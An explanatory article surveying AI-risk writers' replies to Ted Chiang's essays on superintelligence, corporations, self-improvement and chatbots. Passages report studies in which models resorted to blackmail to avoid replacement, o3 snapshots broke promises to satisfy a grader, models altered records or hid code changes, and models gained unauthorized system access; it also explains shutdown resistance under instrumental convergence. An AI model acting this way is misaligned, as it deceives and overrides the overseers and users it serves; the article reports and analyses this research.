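# Replies from the AI-risk community to Ted Chiang, 2017 to 2026

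## Ted Chiang, his critics and the ideas they dispute

Ted Chiang is an American science-fiction writer who has also become a prominent sceptic about artificial intelligence. His reputation as a writer of ideas rests on short fiction rather than novels. By 2017 he had published about fifteen stories, which had won four Hugo and four Nebula awards, and the film *Arrival* adapts one of them. Since 2017 he has also written essays for the general press. He argues that the usual fear of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is directed at the wrong danger. He also argues that the makers and users of AI systems overestimate them. Writers who take the danger of superintelligence seriously have answered him, sometimes with evident regret, since many of them love his fiction.

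### The essays

Five essays matter to the argument.

- December 2017, BuzzFeed News: Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), argued that technologists who imagine a ruthless superintelligence are really picturing their own companies.
- March 2021, *The New Yorker*: "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" disputed the idea that AI programs could go on designing better versions of themselves without end, according to the summary by Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.
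- February 2023, *The New Yorker*: "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" likened the chatbot to an image file that has lost detail in compression, an analogy that the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in a blog entry of the same title, called "brilliant".
- May 2023, *The New Yorker*: "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" asked how to stop AI from helping companies make people's lives worse, in a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, reproduced with approval.
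- June 2026, *The Atlantic*: Chiang, in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, denied that chatbots have feelings or can take moral instruction.

Capitalism is a theme in most of these pieces. In a 2021 podcast interview, which Olsen quotes, Chiang said that most anxieties about technology are best understood as anxieties about "how capitalism will use technology against us". The McKinsey essay takes this idea further than the 2017 essay, in which Chiang doubted the story of the disobedient machine. In the passage Schneier reproduces, Chiang supposes that researchers have built the AI they dream of, one that obeys people entirely and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions, and argues that it could still do as much harm as McKinsey. The *Atlantic* essay is about consciousness and barely discusses catastrophe. It belongs with the others because its argument depends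 on an account of how chatbots work that continues the 2023 dispute.

### Who answered

Most of the replies on AI risk come from the AI-risk community, which the article *Can Humanity Survive AI* calls a "loose-knit group". It consists of rationalist writers and AI-safety researchers who hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. The rationalists belong to a mostly online movement whose members try to reason better by thinking in probabilities and watching for their own biases. AI-safety researchers work on keeping AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. Members of the community disagree, often sharply, about how likely the catastrophe is and how it would come about.

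Much of the arguing happens in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, counts AI among the most pressing problems to work on. The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement with similar aims, and has many of the same readers.

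Some of Chiang's sharper critics are outside the AI-risk community. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, answered the JPEG essay within a week in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), on the long-running academic blog Computational Complexity. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness* (2026), partly agrees with the essay he criticizes, since he thinks current models are unlikely to be conscious, but he objects that Chiang treats a hard question as a beginner's mistake.

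The essays drew very unequal attention. Alexander, one of the community's most widely read writers, replied to the first by name and at length in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* on Slate Star Codex, which drew 362 responses. The 2021 essay got much less attention, though it addresses the community's core beliefs. Web searches bring up only a few replies by name, none of them on LessWrong or the EA Forum, though a post there may well exist under a title that does not mention Chiang. One reply is *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* by cowtrix, a blogger who claims to know more about AI than most people but claims no great expertise. In another, *Until Its Time Comes*, Jetse de Vries accepts most of Chiang's arguments but rejects an assumption on which Chiang's whole essay rests, as well as what Chiang says about understanding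 human consciousness.

Lack of interest in the question cannot explain this. In September of the same year, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated at length how abruptly AI would transform the world. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had long defended the more gradual view. Perhaps the community felt it had already dealt with Chiang's objections, or perhaps few of its members thought a magazine essay worth a rebuttal. Either way, the community's answer for 2021 has to come largely from work its members wrote for each other, and they might have put it differently to Chiang.

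By contrast, the *Atlantic* essay drew at least three replies naming Chiang within two weeks. Shevlin's, dated June 17, points readers to two others: *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness*, by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, and *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, by Bentham's Bulldog. Much more of the record therefore concerns whether chatbots have experiences than whether machines could improve themselves out of human control, though the second question matters more to people who fear a catastrophe.

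### Superintelligence and optimization

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, strongly influenced the community's vocabulary. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it could only play chess. It also excludes groups such as corporations and the scientific community. Bostrom allowed that these groups can do things no single person could, but he argued that they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect and do worse than an individual at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

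So the literature had considered the corporation and set it aside fourteen years before Chiang made the comparison. That does not refute the comparison, because a company can pursue a goal relentlessly without being an intellect. The community has another term for the wider class of things that do this.

An optimization process is anything that steers the world towards a particular kind of outcome. Evolution is the standard example. When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the few bacteria that happen to resist it survive and multiply, and after enough generations the drug stops working. Nothing in the process had a plan, even though the result looks like a clever countermove. Slate Star Codex also counts capitalism, which optimizes for money, and electoral politics, which optimizes for electability. The term is attractive because people can use it without assuming anything about minds. But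 it is so broad that two optimization processes can have almost nothing else in common, and knowing that something is one does not show how fast it moves or whether people could stop it.

### Paperclips and strawberries

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity as a side effect of making as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal they give a superintelligence. The machine resists any attempt to correct the goal and turns first the Earth, then growing stretches of space, into paperclip factories. It harms people because its goal doesn't take them into account, not out of malice.

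Accounts of the paperclip example often give Yudkowsky part of the credit, but his share is hard to establish. Bostrom's paper credits nobody with the example, though it cites Yudkowsky for the proposal that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness" and for an experiment on whether a confined AI could talk its keepers into releasing it.

Chiang discusses a version with strawberries, which the entrepreneur Elon Musk had described to *Vanity Fair* in 2017. An AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them, and may eventually decide it is best to destroy civilisation and plant the whole surface of the Earth with strawberries. As Chiang says, most people find this absurd. Whether it is absurd depends on two claims about goals and one about self-improvement.

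### Could something so clever want something so stupid?

The first claim is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. One such agent would be a machine of superhuman ability whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

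The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. To show how narrow this is, the paper borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom does not dispute Parfit's view that this is irrational, but points out that such a man could still be a superb planner. A reader of Astral Codex Ten makes a related point in a comment, noting that people can know evolution shaped them to leave as many surviving children as possible, yet hardly anyone lives by that principle.

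The thesis is narrower than its critics and some of its supporters make it sound. It is a claim about what is possible in principle, not about how likely anyone is to build a sand-counter. Bostrom notes that it doesn't mean any goal one likes would be easy to install, though he adds that a simple goal like this would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values. There are also small exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

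Someone who, like Chiang, defines "intelligence" more broadly will not be satisfied. He emphasises what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's own course of action is a good idea. He writes that he used to find it odd that these imagined machines could outthink everyone and still lack insight, until he realised that corporations lack it too.

Each side accuses the other of attributing human motives to machines. Bostrom opens with a warning against this, and quotes Yudkowsky on old pulp magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had given an alien insect a man's tastes. In 2017, Chiang accused Silicon Valley of attributing a businessman's motives to a machine.

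### Different goals, the same means

The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. If this is right, some of what a superintelligence would do could be predicted even if its goal could be almost anything.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi places no value on its own existence, and neither does the sand-counter. But each has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then stop calculating digits or counting sand. Each also has a reason to protect its goal. If engineers rewrote the sand-counter to count seashells, it would count less sand, and it would judge the change by its current goal. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For instance, an agent might alter its own goals so that others could trust its promises.

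The idea owes much to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about the "basic drives" of advanced AI in 2008. Bostrom thought "drive" was the wrong word because it suggests the kind of urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Few people have a drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. On this view, the paperclip maximizer can behave as if it had greed, ambition and a love of power without having any of them, which is why the community does not regard it as a description of anyone's character.

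The argument requires an agent that has a goal about the future and is intelligent enough to plan for it. The two theses cannot establish how closely any real system fits that description, because that depends on the system itself.

### The intelligence explosion

What remains is to explain how a machine could become so powerful in the first place. Stories of creations that turn on their makers go back to *Frankenstein* (1818) and earlier, as Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips* observes, but the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself dates only from 1965. It comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good's argument has three steps:

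1. Suppose that people one day build a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
3. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can produce a better one still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

The process in the third step is recursive self-improvement. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in ability that would follow if each improvement made the next one easier. The argument depends mostly on that condition. The second step is nearly true by definition, but the third assumes that better designers keep finding large improvements. It could fail if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the designers' ability.

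Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and, like Chiang, a science fiction writer, revived the idea in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and used "singularity" for the point beyond which the old ways of predicting the future would stop working. Bostrom's 2003 paper cited the essay for what Bostrom called the singularity hypothesis, that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". Chiang's 2021 essay disputes this whole line of thought. Its subtitle, reprinted in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), says the singularity "will probably never come".

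### Language models

None of these arguments was made with chatbots in mind. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models, and they write their answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far.

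Chiang uses an example to show how continuing a text can become a conversation. A model asked to continue a dialogue between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write both parts, and it will do the same for a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI chatbot. If the model is stopped whenever the user is due to speak, a real person can type those lines instead. On Chiang's account, that person is helping to write a script, though she seems to be talking to somebody.

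In 2003, Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and one clearly identified top goal, so that a friendly machine could be relied on to stay friendly. A language model, by contrast, has no line of code that specifies its top goal. Whatever aims it shows in use come from its training and instructions, and people have to infer them from its behavior.

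## 2017 to 2018: is fear of superintelligence a picture of capitalism?

When Chiang joined the debate in December 2017, it was still about the kind of machine Bostrom had described, with a goal that somebody had given it. Chiang asks why a surprising number of technologists believe in Musk's strawberry picker, and suggests that they already know companies that behave like it. He makes little effort to show that such a machine is impossible.

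Chiang argues that the strawberry picker does what every technology start-up would like to do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He sees the same disregard for everyone else in how Uber got more drivers with new cars, by persuading people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducting the payments from their earnings. He also sees a similar lack of outside control. When critics object that people would never give an AI so much freedom, believers reply that the critics have misunderstood and that an off switch wouldn't help. To Chiang this sounds like the libertarianism of an industry that has long assumed governments have no authority over the internet.

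Chiang argues that nothing in the idea of superintelligence requires it to be a ruthless monopolist. He considers the notion so poorly defined that one could imagine it taking almost any form "with equal justification", such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand. Since Silicon Valley imagines a monopolist, he looks to Silicon Valley for the explanation.

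He then turns to insight, which in psychology can mean a patient's awareness of being ill. He thinks the best test of human-level cognition in an AI would be whether it shows insight into its own behavior. The strawberry picker and a corporation would both fail. The people who run a corporation are presumably capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. It presses them to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

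Chiang rejects the more cynical explanation that Google and Facebook spread fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct. If that were the plan, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg would be giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang thinks the fear is probably sincere but reflects an inability to see moderation as a virtue. In his view, billionaires like Musk and Bill Gates have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", expecting a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they did the same.

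This is why Chiang finds talk of "friendly" AI ironic. People want to align a future machine's goals with human goals, yet they did nothing to align Facebook's or Amazon's goals with the public good. He suspects that designing friendly AI is more fun than working out how to regulate an industry, much as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than dealing with global warming. He wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it.

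Only one passage in Chiang's essay deals with the state of the technology. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had just become the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself. Chiang wasn't worried, partly because its methods were no use for physical tasks and a robot that could cook scrambled eggs in your kitchen was still a long way off. That was a fair description of 2017, but it gave little reason to rule out a dangerous machine later.

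### Alexander's reply

BuzzFeed first ran the essay under the headline "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", which is how Alexander cites it on Slate Star Codex. He begins by agreeing with part of it. Corporations and superintelligences would both be non-human optimizers, he says, so we should expect them to be alike in some ways. For example, both can know what people value without caring about it. He argues that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because everyone who works there knows it, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

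Alexander is baffled by the use of this likeness as evidence against the risk. He compares it to arguing that fusion power plants would resemble stars, that stars are therefore the real fusion power plants, and that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. His objection seems right. If anything, the likeness is evidence for the risk, because an optimizer that ignores human values even though it is made of humans gives us some reason to worry about one that isn't made of humans.

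Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a similar objection that week in a blog post, *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). Häggström reads Chiang as arguing that only capitalism poses a real danger because capitalism exists and superintelligence doesn't, and objects that this is a non sequitur. It would be, but Chiang dismisses the fear mainly because of where he thinks it comes from, so this is not quite his argument.

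Alexander recognises Chiang's argument as a charge of projection, which means unconsciously attributing one's own traits to others. He is reluctant to make that charge even against his own psychiatric patients. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is the one who hates them, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He also argues that anyone who looks for resemblances will find some, and illustrates this with a parody in which Einstein and other superstar physicists imagined black holes, stars that suck up everything around them, because the physicists had helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the humanities.

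The method can still have some force, though the joke shows that it is unreliable. If technologists expected a ruthless AI only because they were used to ruthless companies, learning this should make us trust their expectation less. The method's force therefore depends largely on whether the fear has independent support, and Alexander's post barely describes any.

Alexander also disputes the history, tracing the worry to Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Bostrom's paperclip paper appeared the year before Facebook launched. This is a strong reply to the claim that Silicon Valley created the fear, but a weaker one to Chiang's opening question, since an idea from Oxford might still have caught on in California for the reason Chiang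 gives.

Alexander thinks even that wouldn't matter. He compares it to Hollywood celebrities campaigning about global warming. Their industry has turned out to be full of sexual harassment, but nobody concludes that harassment is the real problem and global warming is a projection of the celebrities' guilt.

### What Alexander left out

The first commenter, Sniffnoy, agreed with Alexander but complained that he had not answered Chiang "on the object level", meaning on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Alexander replied that he would if Chiang ever made an object-level argument. Sniffnoy then pointed to one, Chiang's claim that picturing a superintelligence as a genie or a mathematician is as justified as picturing it as a destroyer.

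Other readers of Slate Star Codex took this up. One argued that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only someone lacking imagination would think most of them safe to live alongside. Another argued that the mathematician, if it were powerful enough and cared only about proving theorems, would turn the atoms in your body into more of its own brain so that it could prove better ones. This argument applies instrumental convergence to Chiang's own example. It works if the mathematician wants to prove as many theorems as possible, but a machine that wanted to prove one particular theorem and then stop would have much less reason to do this.

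Other commenters thought Alexander had misread the essay. One of them, komponisto, took Chiang to be saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons tech billionaires think AI is dangerous, and argued that this can't show AI is safe unless capitalism is safe too. Another, yodelyak, thought Chiang's worry might be the main part of the AI problem, because the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are companies that put profit first.

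Both complaints have some merit. Chiang writes that the doomsayers' sincerity "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind, so it was fair for Alexander to answer him on AI. But most of the essay is about how companies behave, and Alexander barely addresses that.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Alexander referred Sniffnoy to his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* for the substantive argument. The FAQ includes an answer to the argument from insight. In its example, someone orders a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly, completely and reliably as possible. Launching every nuclear missile would do this by killing everyone who could have cancer. The machine would understand that people would hate this, but nobody told it to act in a way that people would like. Alexander compares this to people knowing that evolution gave them a sex drive for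 reproduction and using condoms anyway.

The answer is that Chiang's "insight" combines the ability to examine your own conduct with the willingness to change it if it turns out to be bad. A superintelligence would presumably have the ability, but the willingness requires some standard of "bad" other than the goal itself. A person who steps back from an obsessive project can weigh it against family, friends and conscience, but a machine that wanted only strawberries would have nothing else to weigh its plan against, so it would approve the plan every time it reviewed it. Chiang writes that the machine "ought to realize" that planting the whole planet is in nobody's interest, its own included, but on these assumptions the plan does serve the machine's interest. Chiang makes much the same distinction in his remark about managers who have insight and don't use it.

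The weak point is the idea of a single-minded machine. Alexander wrote in 2016 that computers do exactly what people tell them, with no common sense about what the instructions meant. Language models don't fit that description, because they usually understand what a person meant and can explain why a plan is unethical. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a model that recognizes an ethical objection to a plan will act on that objection.

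*Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put 16 leading models in simulated companies with access to sensitive messages and the ability to send emails. Anthropic gave the models only harmless business goals, then had the company threaten to replace them or change direction in a way that conflicted with those goals. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The models often acknowledged the ethical constraints in their written reasoning before going ahead.

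This is roughly the behavior that Alexander's FAQ describes, but the scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). In a later post, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests and described new case studies in which models altered records or hid a code change.

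Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail gives Chiang some support. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behavior came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, Claude picked up a character from stories and warnings people had written, rather than working out for itself that staying switched on is useful for any goal. That character is a devil in somebody's image, but it is no longer only in the minds of the people who fear it, because it sent blackmail emails in a test.

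Stories are a less obvious explanation for the results in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, studied snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's work and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. None of the snapshots had received safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

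| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot did what it predicted the grader would favor, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict. Across 14 coding tests about matters of style, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training went on. People don't use these snapshots, so the result is better evidence about this kind of training than about finished products. But it is uncomfortably close to Chiang's account of managers, who can tell right from wrong but still do what the market rewards.

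None of this amounts to a machine that could destroy civilisation. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They were assessing their own company's models as of summer 2025, and more capable ones have followed.

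### How far is a company like a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky addressed the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated page on the explanatory website Arbital. The page doesn't mention Chiang. Yudkowsky grants that a corporation can far outdo any individual when many people can share the work. Boeing, for example, designs better aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But he argues that much thinking can't be shared this way. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played Go much better than its strongest player.

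A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff, who have interests of their own. A chief executive may hold back for fear of prison, and even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. A paperclip maximizer could think much faster than people, make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and improve its own basic methods. Yudkowsky concludes that it is "derailing" to say corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable enough. Chiang's few lines on vague definitions and scrambled eggs hardly show either.

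A version of the comparison that is harder to answer comes from inside the AI-risk community. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, restates the standard argument for catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The argument seems to carry over, yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. One can answer that corporations are made of people who rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough, but then the original argument has to include these differences and show that AI lacks the same restraints. The essay still treats catastrophe from AI as a reasonable concern, but finds no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

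Yudkowsky lists the missing differences. His list also makes the case for catastrophe depend much more on speed, copying and self-improvement than on a machine having different goals from ours. One commenter on Slate Star Codex argued that an AI would at first have to pay, persuade or threaten people, like anyone else, and that companies and governments are already very good at this. Whether that would hold the AI back depends on how much more capable it was than they are.

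One of these differences could disappear if companies stopped needing people. Alexander had worried about this in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post about replacing workers with robots and then automating corporations themselves. The result he pictured resembles a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use them to conquer territory with more resources. He admitted that this was weird and that he had probably gone too far. But a company with nobody inside to object would be hard to tell apart from the machine Yudkowsky describes, and Chiang and the AI-risk community would then fear the same thing.

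### Obedient machines and their owners

Chiang has kept to his theme since 2017, but his criticism has shifted from the people who fear AI to the people who would own it. According to Olsen, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him in the 2021 interview whether to fear superintelligent AI. The blog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* reprints part of what Chiang said. He asked listeners to imagine the whole world run on Denmark's principles, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then worry much less about a new technology, because losing a job to it would no longer ruin them.

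This is a persuasive answer about unemployment, but it doesn't address superintelligence, because a generous welfare state would not help much against a machine that resists being switched off. It might help indirectly, if companies under less pressure to cut costs were slower to hand decisions to machines they didn't understand.

Chiang's 2023 McKinsey essay is harder to dismiss, because he assumes an AI that obeys, which is most of what the AI-risk community wants, and still expects harm. In the passage that Schneier reproduces, Chiang also considers the obvious fix of building an AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions. He compares this to starting a consulting firm that gives only such advice. He argues that large companies would keep hiring McKinsey because it would do more for their shareholders, and that most would choose their AI the same way.

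Alexander had seen part of this problem. His *Superintelligence FAQ* asks what would happen if Google built a superintelligence that did exactly what Google's chief executive wanted. He writes that this would give one person a great deal of power, and that it would be unfortunate if people worked so hard to stop machines from taking over the world, only for the chief executive to order a takeover. He hoped for a machine that shared human morality and could refuse such an order. Chiang's point about McKinsey is that this machine would lose customers to one that obeyed.

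The FAQ makes a similar argument about competition between developers. Even if twenty teams keep their superintelligences safely locked up, a twenty-first may be less careful. Both sides expect competition to defeat good intentions, but Chiang expects it to produce companies that make people's lives worse, while Alexander feared it would produce a machine that nobody controls.

Ordinary corporate carelessness can also contribute to the second danger. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests in which they should have had no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with one of its testing partners. The models may have been doing only what a hacking test requires, so the incident is better evidence about how companies contain their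 AI than about the AI's goals.

Chiang said in an interview with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026), in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, that it was easy to see how AI helps capital against labor, but "very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital". He also found it useful to think of AI the way the writer Ali Alkhatib does, as a project to move authority from individuals towards centralized power. He noted that AI's promoters like to call it a mere tool, such as a hammer, while insisting that it will transform the world in a way hammers never could. Economic data could test the claim about labor, but even a clear fall in workers' share of national income would not prove it, because that share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

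## 2021: can computers make themselves smarter?

Most stories about a machine that escapes human control depend on it becoming far more capable than its makers. Chiang (2021) addressed that step in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, arguing that nobody has given a good reason to expect Good's intelligence explosion. He didn't claim to have shown that such an explosion is impossible, and he doubted that anyone could.

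### A definition and a very clever person

Chiang begins with St Anselm, who in the eleventh century defined God as the greatest being we can imagine and concluded that God must exist, because a God who didn't would be less great. He thinks Good's argument also relies heavily on how it defines its first machine.

The comparison is a little unfair to Good, who said only what would follow if someone built such a machine, and did not infer that one must exist. It works better against his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. How far a clever machine could improve its own design is an empirical question that a definition can't settle. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the same point against sceptics who define "self-improvement" so demandingly that a machine could invent powerful technologies without meeting the definition.

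Chiang then imagines recursive self-improvement in people. He measures intelligence by I.Q. because he thinks believers in an intelligence explosion assume that a single number can capture intelligence. In his example, a person with an I.Q. of 300 works out how to raise someone from 300 to 350, that person works out how to reach 400, and so on. He objects that many people have an I.Q. of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them has raised anyone from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. He allows that 300 may be the minimum needed to raise anyone's I.Q. at all. Even then, such a person might only be able to bring others up to 200, which would be a wonderful achievement but would end in a plateau.

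The blogger cowtrix thinks Chiang's steps are too big. A student with an I.Q. of 301 is easier to imagine than one of 350, and fifty one-point steps would also reach 350. This argument only works if the later steps are no harder than the first. If each gain were half the size of the one before, a person who began by gaining one point would never gain more than two points in total.

cowtrix also objects that AI researchers don't believe in a single number for intelligence. An explosion doesn't need one. Alexander made this case in a later post, answering the charge that people who expect superintelligence are "platonists" about intelligence, who treat it as a real essence behind particular skills. He compared it to strength. Different measures of strength tend to go together, so we can call one person stronger than another without believing in an essence of strength. A machine could likewise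 get better at most mental tasks with no single quantity rising inside it. One of his readers accepted this but noted that it only shows that machine intelligence could increase, which is much less than an explosion.

The I.Q. example has a more serious weakness. People can't rewrite a brain, so their failure to make each other smarter may reflect a lack of access more than a lack of intelligence. Engineers can change any part of an AI program, though they may not know what to change.

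### Knobs, faster hardware and compilers

Chiang expects ignorance of how intelligent systems work to be the obstacle to making them smarter. Scientists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still don't completely understand its behavior. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion reply that one can raise a system's intelligence without understanding the system, by finding the right "intelligence knob", but Chiang knows of few good candidates.

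Chiang spends the most time on faster hardware. He imagines running a program as capable as an average human programmer for a year on a computer a hundred times as fast, which he compares to locking a programmer in a room for a century. At a thousand lines of code for each day of that century, the program could almost write Windows XP by itself. But he argues that making a smarter AI would take a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never have, even with unlimited time.

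cowtrix answers that computing power is the knob. The blogger appeals to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that clever human ideas about how to improve an AI tend to lose to simply using more computation. The two writers have different uses of computing power in mind. Chiang is speeding up a finished program, whereas cowtrix is talking about training a bigger one. On training, cowtrix was right: language models improved enormously over the next few years, in large part because companies trained them with far more computation, and nobody needed to understand the resulting networks in detail. It was people who turned the knob, however, and they paid heavily for the chips.

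Chiang's best-developed example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. A programmer with a slow compiler, CompilerZero, writes a better one and uses CompilerZero to translate it. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs but is slow itself, because CompilerZero made it. So the programmer has CompilerOne translate its own source code. This yields CompilerTwo, which is fast and also produces fast programs. The compiler has improved itself, but only once, because translating the same code with CompilerTwo produces another CompilerTwo. Programmers have used this trick since the 1960s, and all the progress in compilers since then has come from people.

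This describes compilers well, but a compiler can't have a new idea about how to write compilers. In Chiang's story the programmer has the idea, and Good's argument was about a machine that could do the programmer's job. cowtrix likes the analogy for a different reason. Someone can hide malicious code in a compiler so that it passes the code on to every compiler it builds, even though the malicious code doesn't appear in the source code. An AI that builds its successor might pass on its own faults in a similar way.

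Chiang's last objection concerns generality. Programmers can optimize a chess program because they know it will only ever receive chess moves. Specialization also helps compilers. A compiler for Halide, a language used only for image processing, can match or beat a human programmer, but it can't compile itself because Halide lacks the features needed to write a compiler. Chiang asks how anyone could optimize a program for every possible situation, including those nobody has met before, and he wants better evidence than successes at narrow tasks.

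This was a reasonable question in 2021, but a single language model can now write code, translate and discuss a legal case without its developers having planned for each request, which answers much of it. Chiang also overstates what an intelligence explosion requires when he says that it implies "essentially no limit" to optimization. As cowtrix points out, there may well be a limit, but we have no reason to think it lies near human ability.

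### Civilisations that improve themselves

Chiang does believe in one kind of recursive self-improvement. People born ten thousand years ago were as intelligent as we are, but we have inherited their inventions, including mental tools such as Arabic numerals, double-entry bookkeeping and calculus. Each tool helps people invent the next. Inventing calculus didn't make Newton more intelligent, and it mostly benefited others, who built on it.

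This is why Chiang expects little from a single AI working alone. James Watson and Francis Crick were active for decades after they published the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people made the later breakthroughs, such as DNA sequencing. Chiang thinks that copies of Watson and Crick running at a hundred times normal speed would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

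de Vries, a fiction writer who replied within days of the essay, objects that nobody builds AI in isolation. Search engines and neural networks draw constantly on what people write and do, and researchers and their programs find improvements together. So if civilisation is what improves itself, AI is already part of the process. De Vries even suggests that a visitor from a century ago would see the smartphone as proof of an intelligence explosion. That stretches the term a good deal, but his main point removes most of the force of Chiang's solitary programmer.

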